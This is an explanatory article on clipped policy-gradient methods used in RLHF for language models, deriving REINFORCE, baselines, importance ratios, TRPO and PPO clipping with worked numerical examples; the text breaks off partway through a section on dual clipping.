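# Clipped policy-gradient methods in reinforcement learning from human feedback for language models

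## What is being trained, and what is a policy gradient?

Clipped policy-gradient methods are reinforcement learning algorithms that adjust a model in small, limited steps. In reinforcement learning, the model produces something, a rule scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The first clipped method was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested on simulated robots and Atari games. A few years later, PPO became the standard way to train language models on human judgements, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

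A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). After first training the model on internet text, developers train it further in several rounds called "post-training". Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides these rounds into three types: training on example answers, training on human preferences (which includes RLHF), and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Clipped methods are used in the last two, which differ in how the model's answers are scored. In RLHF, the score comes from another model.

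### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of the recipe that most later work starts from. Its model, InstructGPT, is a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The developers then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers by raising the probability of each token in them, without using a score.

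Next comes the reward model. For some 33,000 prompts the contractors saw between four and nine responses and ranked them from best to worst, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The developers then trained a separate network to take in a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and put out one number, $R_\phi(x,y)$. Training minimises a logistic loss over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(R_\phi(x,y_w) - R_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

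where $y_w$ is the response the human preferred and $y_l$ the one they liked less. The difference between two scores is thus the log-odds that a human will prefer one response to the other. A gap of 0 means a coin toss, a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, a gap of 2 means 88%. If the model puts a gap of 1 between two responses and the human agrees, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if the human disagrees, it is 1.31.

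The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the contractors' demonstrations had an average score of zero. The score is also a statistical estimate of the preferences of people who don't always agree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time.

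The last stage is reinforcement learning. The SFT model writes responses to about 31,000 new prompts, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the SFT model to raise its scores. No human looks at these responses. The developers also penalize the model for drifting away from its SFT starting point, and this penalty is separate from clipping.

### Writing as a sequence of decisions

*Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) describes text generation in terms of the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus all the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. The new state is the old one with that token added at the end, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. The reward is zero until the model emits its end-of-text token, and the reward at that step is the whole score $R(x,y)$.

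The policy, written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$, is the rule that gives each action its probability in each state. Here it is the language model, and $\theta$ stands for its weights, often many billions of numbers. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

Ouyang and colleagues described the same set-up more coarsely, as a "bandit" problem in which one prompt gets one response and one score, and the episode ends. The two descriptions lead to the same basic gradient. The difference matters only when someone tries to work out which tokens in a response were responsible for its score.

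### The policy gradient

The aim is to raise the expected reward. For one prompt that is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, R(x,y),$$

a sum over every response the model could write. The obvious move is to differentiate the reward with respect to the weights, as in ordinary neural network training. It fails because, as Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) note in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, the score attaches to a sampled string of discrete tokens, and there is usually no smooth path from the score back through the sampling to the weights.

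What does vary smoothly is the probability of each response. The reward of a given response is a fixed number, so the derivative falls on the probabilities alone:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This is still a sum over an astronomical number of responses. The chain rule gives $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, hence $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$ (the "log-derivative trick"), and substituting that in turns the sum into an average over responses that the model itself writes:

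$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[R(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

The last step uses the rule that the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms. We can now estimate the gradient easily by sampling some responses, scoring them, and averaging over the samples. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in weight space that makes token $a_t$ more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in it. Supervised fine-tuning follows the same direction for the tokens in a human-written answer, while the policy gradient uses the model's own answers and weights each by its score.

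Williams (1992) published this estimator in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* under the name REINFORCE. He proved that the average update points along the gradient of expected reward. He also covered episodes of many steps with a single reward at the end, which is the case that matters for text.

### Baselines and the advantage

REINFORCE is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose every response gets a positive score. Then every sampled response becomes more likely when it turns up, bad ones included, and the good ones win out only because the push behind them is stronger. The cure, also in Williams's paper, is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the reward. This leaves the average gradient alone, because probabilities always sum to 1:

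$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = b\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The one condition is that $b$ must not depend on the response whose reward it adjusts.

A toy example shows how much a baseline helps. The response is a single token, A or B, and one adjustable weight $z$ sets the probability of A through $\pi(A)=\sigma(z)$. Currently, $\pi(A)=0.2$ and $\pi(B)=0.8$. The reward model scores A at 3 and B at 2, so the expected reward is $0.2\times3+0.8\times2=2.2$. The derivative of the sampled token's log-probability with respect to $z$ is $1-\pi(A)=0.8$ for A and $-\pi(A)=-0.2$ for B. The table gives the gradient estimate from one sample, with the raw reward and with the expected reward of 2.2 as baseline.

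| Sampled token | Chance | Reward | Gradient, no baseline | Reward minus 2.2 | Gradient, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 3 | +2.40 | +0.8 | +0.64 |
| B | 0.8 | 2 | −0.40 | −0.2 | +0.04 |
| Average | | 2.2 | +0.16 | 0 | +0.16 |
| Standard deviation | | | 1.12 | | 0.24 |

Both estimators average +0.16, the true gradient, which favours A. Without a baseline, four samples in five wrongly push the weight towards B, and the method relies on an occasional large correction when A is sampled. With the baseline, both outcomes push the weight towards A, and the noise falls by a factor of more than four.

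"Reward minus what one expected" is the idea behind the advantage. Write $V(s)$ for the expected final reward from state $s$ if the current model carries on from there, and $Q(s,a)$ for the expected final reward if it first takes action $a$. The advantage is

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

A positive advantage means the token is better than the model's average behaviour at that point, so training should make it more likely. A negative one means the opposite. Because the text so far and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and the model receives no reward before the end, the advantage of any token but the last is the change in expected score it causes. If the expected score was 1.2 before the word "unfortunately" and 0.9 after it, the advantage of that word is −0.3.

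Nobody knows $V$ exactly, so engineers estimate it. Ouyang and colleagues ran PPO with a critic, a second network trained to predict the expected reward at each token. An option that takes less compute is to sample several responses to the same prompt and use the average score of the others as each response's baseline. Every token in a response then has the same advantage. The choice of baseline affects how noisy training is and how accurately it assigns credit to individual tokens. This choice is independent of clipping, although comparisons between algorithms often change both at once.

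### Reusing a batch, and the probability ratio

The expectation in the policy gradient is over responses sampled from $\pi_\theta$, the model with its current weights. Such responses are called on-policy data. Strictly on-policy training requires generating a batch of responses, making one update, then discarding the batch and generating a new one.

Using each batch for only one update is wasteful because generating the responses is the slow part. A model must write a response one token at a time, but it can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished response in a single parallel pass, which Han and Hu describe as typically much faster. Engineers therefore try to get more than one update from each batch. Lambert says one to four gradient steps per batch is common.

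From the second step on, the data is off-policy, meaning that a slightly different model wrote it. The average is then taken over the wrong distribution, and Schulman and colleagues call it "not well-justified" to take repeated steps on the plain policy-gradient loss using the same data. Data can also be off-policy without being reused. Large training systems often keep generating responses while the weights change, so a response may be several updates old by the time it is used. In *FlashREINFORCE*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained with responses about four to eight updates out of date. Large systems also commonly use different software to generate and to train, and the two programs can compute somewhat different probabilities from identical weights.

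The standard correction is importance sampling. To estimate an average under one distribution from samples of another, weight each sample by how much more likely it is under the distribution one cares about. Call the model that wrote the batch the old policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The weight for a token is the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

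In the toy case, if a few updates raise the probability of A from 0.2 to 0.3, the ratio for A is $0.3/0.2=1.5$ and the ratio for B is $0.7/0.8=0.875$. The new policy's expected reward is $0.3\times3+0.7\times2=2.3$. Weighting the old samples by these ratios gives the same value without generating new text: $0.2\times1.5\times3+0.8\times0.875\times2=2.3$.

Apart from the software differences just mentioned, every ratio equals 1 on the first update with a new batch, so the weighted gradient $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the ordinary policy gradient. The ratios move away from 1 as updates accumulate.

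For responses longer than one token, the exact correction multiplies the ratios of all the tokens in the response, and the product can become very large or very small. If each of 500 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 145; at 0.99 each, it is about 0.007. A handful of responses would then dominate the batch, so PPO and most of its descendants weight each token by its own ratio only. Han and Hu point out that this ratio corrects the choice of token at each state, but the states themselves, which are the partial responses, still come from the old policy. The per-token gradient is therefore a biased estimate of the true one. The bias is small while the two policies are close together and can grow as they separate.

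### Two measures of distance

Total variation (TV) is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, or equivalently the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q) = \tfrac12 \sum_a |p(a)-q(a)|.$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is an average log-ratio:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

In the toy case, the old policy is (0.2, 0.8) and the new one is (0.3, 0.7). The total variation between them is $\tfrac12(0.1+0.1)=0.1$, because a tenth of the probability has moved from B to A. The KL divergence from old to new is $0.2\log(0.2/0.3)+0.8\log(0.8/0.7)\approx0.026$, using natural logarithms. From new to old it is about 0.028, so KL is not symmetric and therefore not a true distance. Both measures are zero only when the distributions are identical. KL has no upper limit, unlike total variation,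 which is at most 1.

The two are linked by Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}^2 \le \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}$, so a small KL guarantees a small TV (here $0.01 \le 0.013$). There is a link to the probability ratio as well. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use the identity

$$\mathrm{TV}(\pi_{\text{old}},\pi_\theta) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\big[\,|\rho-1|\,\big],$$

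and the toy numbers bear it out: $\tfrac12(0.2\times0.5+0.8\times0.125)=0.1$. The ratio of one sampled token is therefore a very rough reading of how far the whole distribution has moved. In the example it would suggest 0.25 if the sample happened to be A and about 0.06 if it was B.

### Current, old and reference

Three versions of the same language model appear in RLHF, and mixing up two of them is the commonest error on this subject.

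| Policy | What it is | When it changes | What starts from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, $\pi_\theta$ | The model in training | At every gradient step | Nothing: it is the one that moves |
| Old, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ | The snapshot that wrote the present batch | With each new batch | The probability ratio, and so clipping |
| Reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | A frozen copy, usually the SFT model | Normally never | The KL penalty |

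Clipping limits movement away from the old policy by cutting off a token's gradient once its ratio has moved far enough in the favoured direction. The KL penalty discourages drift from the reference policy, which is the starting point. The two are easy to confuse because KL divergence can measure the gap from either policy. Schulman and colleagues also tested a version of PPO that replaced clipping with a KL penalty towards the old policy, but in RLHF "KL penalty" usually means the one towards the reference policy. The current, old and reference policies are also identical at the very start of training, which adds to the confusion.

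The old policy and the reference policy drift apart during training. If each batch raises a token's probability by 20%, a token that starts at 1% reaches about 6% after ten batches. The ratio to the old policy reaches only 1.2 in each round, because each new batch resets it to 1, but by the end the token is about six times as likely as it was under the reference policy.

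## Why limit how far one update can move the model?

Reusing a batch with per-token probability ratios leaves the gradient biased, and the bias grows as the current policy moves away from the old one. Theorists worked out how large this bias can get long before anyone trained language models this way. Their results explain why PPO and related methods limit each update, but give much less guidance on what the limit should be.

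### Where the estimate goes wrong

Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved an exact formula for the difference in expected reward between two policies, now usually called the performance difference identity. For text with a single score at the end it reads

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

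where $A_{\text{old}}$ is the advantage of a token judged by the old policy's expected scores. The proof is short. Each token's advantage is the change in expected score that the token causes, so when we add the advantages along a response, everything in between cancels. What remains is $R(y)-V_{\text{old}}(x)$, the final score minus what the old policy expected from the prompt. Averaging that over the new policy's responses gives the left-hand side.

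The trouble is that the average runs over responses from the new policy, which hasn't written any yet. The workaround is to apply the per-token ratios to the old policy's responses:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \rho_t\, A_{\text{old}}(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

This is the surrogate objective, an estimate of the gain in expected reward that needs only the existing batch.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) expresses the part of the true gain that the surrogate omits as a sum over states. Each term is the difference in how often the two policies visit a state, multiplied by the new policy's average advantage there. Both factors are zero when the policies are identical and grow roughly in proportion to the change in policy, so the error grows roughly with the square of that change. The surrogate therefore has the same value and gradient as the true gain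 at the old policy. A small enough step that raises the surrogate also raises the true gain, but this doesn't establish how small the step must be.

Suppose a response has two places where the model can insert a warning. The reward model gives a score of 1 for exactly one warning and 0 for none or two. A single weight sets the probability $q$ of a warning at each place. The old policy has $q=0.2$, so its expected reward is $2\times0.2\times0.8=0.32$.

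| New $q$ | Expected reward according to the surrogate | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.32 |
| 1.0 | 1.28 | 0.00 |

At $q=0.3$ the surrogate is off by 0.02. At $q=1$ it predicts 1.28, which is more than any response can score, while the true reward is zero. The error arises at the second place. Under the old policy, 80% of responses reach it without a warning, so adding one there is usually right. The surrogate still uses that 80% at $q=1$, although every response from the new policy already contains a warning by then and gets a second. An optimiser that maximised this surrogate with no limit would move straight to $q=1$.

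### A lower bound on the improvement

Kakade and Langford also proved a guarantee, but only for updates that mix a small fraction of a second policy into the old one. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, found such mixtures unwieldy and extended the guarantee to any pair of policies:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \;\ge\; L(\pi) - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2, \qquad \alpha = \max_s \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

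The first term on the right is the surrogate, and the second is a penalty for moving. In the penalty, $\alpha$ is the total variation in whichever state the two policies differ most, and $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. The discount factor $\gamma$ comes from robotics and games, where a reward $t$ steps away counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value. Very roughly, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of steps that matter, which is 100 when $\gamma=0.99$. (Some later statements of the theorem, including the one Qi and colleagues use, have a 2 where this one has a 4.)

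If the total variation distance between two policies is at most $\alpha$ in every state, we can run both on shared random numbers so that they choose the same action at least $1-\alpha$ of the time. The surrogate accounts correctly for the first disagreement, so errors come only from responses with two or more. For small $\alpha$, the chance of two is of order $\alpha^2$, which gives an intuitive explanation for the square.

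Maximising the right-hand side guarantees that the expected reward won't fall. The surrogate and the penalty are both zero at the old policy, so the maximum is at least zero, and the true gain is at least as large as the maximum. Repeating this with every batch therefore never lowers the expected reward. The argument assumes exact advantages, but in practice they have to be estimated. In RLHF, the guarantee would also apply only to the reward model's score, so an update that improves the score could still lead to responses that people like less.

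Engineers usually work with KL divergence instead, because it has a convenient quadratic approximation. Pinsker's inequality makes this possible by guaranteeing that a large enough penalty on KL also covers the penalty on $\alpha^2$. The 2015 paper used a looser version, $\mathrm{TV}^2\le\mathrm{KL}$, which replaces $\alpha^2$ with the largest KL over all states. Language-model papers still start from this theory. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, states the same bound and offers either TV or KL as the limit.

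### Trust-region policy optimisation

The penalty is far too cautious to use as it stands. With $\gamma=0.99$ its coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and Schulman and colleagues note that the resulting steps would be very small. They also found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably. Their algorithm, trust-region policy optimisation (TRPO), therefore maximises the surrogate subject to a hard limit on distance:

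$$\max_\theta\; L(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big] \le \delta.$$

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the limit. The limit applies to the average KL over the states in the batch, because enforcing it in every possible state is impractical.

For each batch, TRPO finds a change in the weights, $u$, in four steps:

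1. It replaces the surrogate with a straight-line approximation, $L\approx g^\top u$, where $g$ is the ordinary policy gradient.
2. It replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic, $\tfrac12 u^\top F u$. The divergence is zero at the old weights and can't be negative, so it has no slope there and the curvature is the first thing that matters. The matrix $F$, called the Fisher information matrix, holds that curvature for every pair of weights.
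3. It solves $Fv=g$ for the best direction $v$, then sets $u=\beta v$ with $\beta=\sqrt{2\delta/(v^\top F v)}$, the longest step the quadratic allows. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method for such equations, needs only products of $F$ with a vector, so the computer never has to store $F$ itself. Ten iterations were enough in the 2015 experiments.
4. It runs a line search: it tries the full step, measures the actual surrogate and the actual KL, and keeps shrinking the step until the surrogate has improved and the KL is within the limit.

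In the warning example, let $q=\sigma(z)$, so the old weight is $z=-1.386$ and the curvature is $q(1-q)=0.16$. With a limit of $\delta=0.01$, the longest step the approximation allows is $\sqrt{0.02/0.16}\approx0.354$, which raises $q$ from 0.2 to about 0.263. The true KL divergence is then 0.0107, slightly over the limit, so the line search rejects the step. Halving the step gives $q\approx0.23$ and a divergence of 0.0026, which passes. The overshoot is trivial here, but the approximations can be very inaccurate in a neural network. Schulman and colleagues report that without the line search, TRPO occasionally took steps so large that performance collapsed.

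The experiments in *Trust Region Policy Optimization* support limiting how far one update can move the policy. On simulated robots, the paper compared TRPO with the natural policy gradient, which uses the same direction but a fixed step-size coefficient instead of a fixed KL limit. Even with the best of several coefficients, the natural gradient never got the hopping and walking robots to move forward, whereas TRPO solved every task. The paper could test the theoretically correct version, which limits the maximum KL, only on a simple pole-balancing problem, where it learned somewhat more slowly than the average-KL version. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that an update under the average-KL limit can make the policy worse only by a bounded amount, which depends on $\delta$.

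The original theorem still didn't guarantee that TRPO's steps would improve the policy. The robot experiments used $\gamma=0.99$ and $\delta=0.01$. For a step that uses the whole allowance, the KL form of the penalty is at least 396 times the largest advantage. The discounted advantages of an entire episode can't add up to more than 100 times the largest one, so the lower bound on the gain is negative however good the step looks, although TRPO usually improved the policy in practice.

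### Why TRPO is costly for large networks

The largest network in the 2015 paper had 33,500 weights, so its full Fisher matrix would have had about 1.1 billion entries. For a language model with 7 billion weights, the matrix would have about $5\times10^{19}$. Conjugate gradients avoids storing the matrix, but each product with $F$ takes about as much computation as a gradient, so ten products per update would take up more than 90% of the computation. Schulman and colleagues estimated $F$ from a tenth of the data, which reduced the extra computation to about that of one more gradient.

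That trick works when large batches are quick to collect, but in RLHF generating the samples is the slow part. On the robot tasks, TRPO used between 50,000 and a million simulation steps for each update. Sun (2023), in *Trust-Region-Free Policy Optimization for Stochastic Policies*, says TRPO is resource-intensive because it needs many on-policy samples and many conjugate-gradient steps.

Large vocabularies add a memory problem. The KL divergence at one position depends on the probability of every token that could have come next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a batch of 500 responses of 1,000 tokens each involves 50 billion probabilities per policy. Qi and colleagues call the direct computation of such divergences memory-prohibitive for language models. PPO needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, and it trains with ordinary gradients. A fixed KL penalty with ordinary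 gradient training would have been easier still, but in the 2017 PPO paper Schulman and colleagues report that their experiments showed it wasn't enough.

### The bound for text generation

The classical theorem can't apply directly to RLHF in the form described so far. A response has a finite length and its score arrives undiscounted, so $\gamma=1$ and the penalty is infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement for responses of at most $T$ tokens. Their identity, which *Stale but Stable* (2026) also derives, gives the error of the surrogate exactly:

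$$L(\pi) - \big[J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[R(y)\sum_t(\rho_t-1)\Big(1-\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big)\Big].$$

Each term multiplies the change at one token by the change in everything after it. If only one token's probabilities have changed, every term is zero and the surrogate is exact.

Let $\xi$ be the largest absolute reward and $D$ the largest total variation at any state. At each position, the average of $|\rho_t-1|$ is at most $2D$. The rest of the response, which has at most $T-t$ tokens, contributes a factor of at most $2(T-t)D$. Adding up over all positions gives

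$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,D^2.$$

The bound is quite good for the warning example, where $T=2$ and $\xi=1$. The penalty is $4(q-0.2)^2$, twice the surrogate's true error of $2(q-0.2)^2$. The lower bound is highest at $q=0.35$, where it guarantees a gain of 0.09, and the real gain is 0.135. Starting again from $q=0.35$ leads to $q=0.425$. Each round halves the remaining distance to $q=0.5$, where the policy performs best.

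For long responses, the bound can be vacuous. With $T=1000$, $\xi=1$ and $D=0.01$, the penalty is $2\times1000\times999\times0.0001\approx200$, but rewards between −1 and 1 can't fall by more than 2. The penalty is large for the reason given in the shared-random-numbers argument. Two policies that disagree on 1% of tokens will almost certainly choose different tokens somewhere in a thousand, and after that they are continuing different texts. $D$ is also a maximum over all states, so one unusual partial response can set the penalty for the whole update.

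Qi and colleagues offer a second bound that avoids both problems. It uses the fact that total variation never exceeds 1, however much text follows:

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge L(\pi) - 4\xi\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\sum_t \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The expectation sums the divergence over the tokens of each response and averages only across responses, although it is called an average divergence. If the total variation averages 0.0001 per token, a response of a thousand tokens has a sum of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.4.

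That is much tighter than 200, but it still can't guarantee an improvement. The surrogate is at most $2\xi$ times the same sum, or 0.2 here, so the guaranteed gain is never better than −0.2. A simpler argument gives the same limit without the surrogate. The total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole responses is at most the sum of the token-level terms, 0.1, so the expected reward can't change by more than 0.2 in either direction. The second bound therefore limits the damage an update can do, but it gives the same protection to any update this small, regardless of direction.

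The first bound guarantees an improvement only for very small steps. Even for the largest possible surrogate, the penalty would cancel the gain unless $D$ were below $1/(T-1)$, which is about 0.001 for a thousand tokens. For a more realistic surrogate gain of 0.05, $D$ would have to be below 0.00016.

Typical clip ranges are much wider than this. Qi and colleagues give 0.2 as a typical value, and their baseline runs allowed ratios up to 1.28. If every possible token's ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation in a state could reach 0.1, which is a hundred times the loosest limit above, and the first penalty would be about 20,000. Keeping total variation below 0.001 this way would take a clip range of about 0.002. Qi and colleagues also propose an alternative to clipping that acts directly on total variation, but even its thresholds are 0.15 to 0.2.

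These bounds describe the worst case, in which every token shifts by the maximum and every error lowers the reward, so a step that exceeds them may still be good. The theory gives a sound reason to keep updates small, because the surrogate's error grows faster than its predicted gain as updates get larger. But it doesn't justify a clip range of 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.4, and choosing a value requires experiments.

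## How does the clipped objective work?

PPO replaces TRPO's limit on the whole policy with a rule for each token. The rule uses the token's probability ratio $\rho_t$ and its estimated advantage $\hat A_t$ (the hat marks an estimate). The objective that Schulman and colleagues proposed in 2017 is

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],$$

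where the average runs over the tokens in the batch. The clip function returns $\rho_t$ when it lies between the two limits and the nearer limit when it doesn't. Developers choose the clip range $\epsilon$. The 2017 paper suggests 0.2, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range.

The product $\rho_t\hat A_t$ is the token's contribution to the ordinary surrogate objective. The clipped product is the same thing with the ratio held inside the limits. Because PPO takes the smaller of the two, only one limit matters for any given token. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) rewrites the objective to show this:

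$$\min(\cdots) = \begin{cases} \min(\rho_t,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t & \text{if } \hat A_t \ge 0,\\ \max(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon)\,\hat A_t & \text{if } \hat A_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

For a token that did better than expected, the clipped objective stops increasing once the token's probability ratio (its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it) rises above an upper limit. For a token that did worse than expected, the objective stops increasing once the ratio falls below a lower limit. In both cases, the objective is not clipped when the ratio moves in the opposite direction.

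### A policy gradient with a mask

The old policy is fixed, so the log-derivative trick gives $\nabla_\theta\rho_t = \rho_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$. Whenever the minimum equals $\rho_t\hat A_t$, the token contributes its usual policy gradient, weighted by the ratio. When the minimum equals a limit times $\hat A_t$, the contribution is a constant and its gradient is zero. The whole gradient is therefore

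$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\big[M_t\,\rho_t\,\hat A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\big],$$

$$M_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t>0 \text{ and } \rho_t>1+\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{if } \hat A_t<0 \text{ and } \rho_t<1-\epsilon,\\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

*Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the mask as one condition: $M_t=1$ if $\hat A_t(\rho_t-1)\le 0$ or $|\rho_t-1|\le\epsilon$. A token keeps its gradient if its probability hasn't changed much, or if it has changed in the opposite direction to the one the advantage favors. The clip fraction is the share of tokens with $M_t=0$.

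The table works through six cases with $\epsilon=0.2$.

| Advantage | Ratio | $\rho\hat A$ | Clipped product | Minimum | Mask | Weight on the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1 | +1.2 |
| +2 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 | +2.2 |
| +2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.6 | −1.2 | −1.6 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 1.1 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | 1 | −2.2 |
| −2 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | 1 | −3.0 |

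Clipping removes the gradient for both the good token with a ratio of 1.5 and the bad token with a ratio of 0.6. The good token is already 50% more likely than when the batch was generated, and raising its probability further would leave its term at 2.4. The bad token is already 40% less likely, and lowering its probability further would leave its term at −1.6.

Two other rows have ratios outside the range but keep their gradient. The good token at 0.6 has become less likely, and the bad token at 1.5 has become more likely. This can happen because all tokens share the same weights, so a step that raises one token's probability may lower another's. If PPO clipped the ratio without taking the minimum, these two terms would be stuck at 1.6 and −2.4 with no gradient, and training could no longer correct the mistake. The minimum picks the unclipped product in exactly these cases. *KLip-PPO* (2026)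 notes that the gradient vanishes only where it would move the ratio further outside the range.

### What the minimum does in the warning example

In the earlier example with two places for a warning, the plain surrogate rises in a straight line from the old policy's $q=0.2$ to $q=1$, where the true reward is zero.

With exact advantages and $\epsilon=0.2$, the clipped objective starts with a slope of 1.2, the same as the surrogate's. But at $q=0.24$ the ratio for inserting a warning reaches 1.2, most of the terms pushing $q$ upwards drop out, and the slope falls to 0.08. At $q=0.36$ the ratio for leaving a warning out reaches 0.8, the remaining upward terms drop out, and the slope becomes −0.20. The objective therefore peaks at $q=0.36$, where the true expected reward is 0.46, up from 0.32. A clip range of 0.1 would put the peak at 0.28, and 0.3 would put it at 0.44.

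The objective slopes downward beyond the peak because of responses that already had a warning. A second warning in these responses has an advantage of −0.8, and the minimum keeps that token's gradient however far its ratio rises. Without the minimum, the objective would be flat from 0.36 onwards, so the gradient would not bring $q$ back if a step overshot.

Schulman and colleagues call the clipped objective a pessimistic bound because it never exceeds the surrogate, but it isn't a lower bound on the true reward. In the example at $q=1$, adding the old policy's 0.32 to put the clipped objective on the same scale as the true reward gives 0.25, while the true reward is 0.

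A token's ratio can still move outside the clipping range, because the mask removes only that token's own gradient while other tokens keep changing the shared weights. Once the ratio of a token with a positive advantage passes 1.2, the clipped objective doesn't push it back. If the generating and training software compute the same probabilities, every ratio starts at 1, so the first gradient step on a batch is the same with or without clipping, and the learning rate alone controls its size. In that case, clipping has no effect when developers take only one step per batch.

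### Dual clipping

For a token with a negative advantage, $\rho_t\hat A_t$ has no lower limit as the ratio grows. Suppose a token has an advantage of −2, and its probability has risen from 0.001 under the old policy to 0.05 under the current one. The ratio is 50, and the weight on the token's gradient is −100. A token with an advantage of +2 has a weight of at most 2.4, so this one token would outweigh more than forty of those.

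Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem at Tencent while training a system to play one-on-one matches of the video game Honor of Kings. Their training data came from many versions of the policy, some of them quite different from the current one, so very large ratios were a real risk. They added a floor for negative advantages:

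$$\max\Big(\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\hat A_t\big),\; c\,\hat A_t\Big), \qquad c>1.$$

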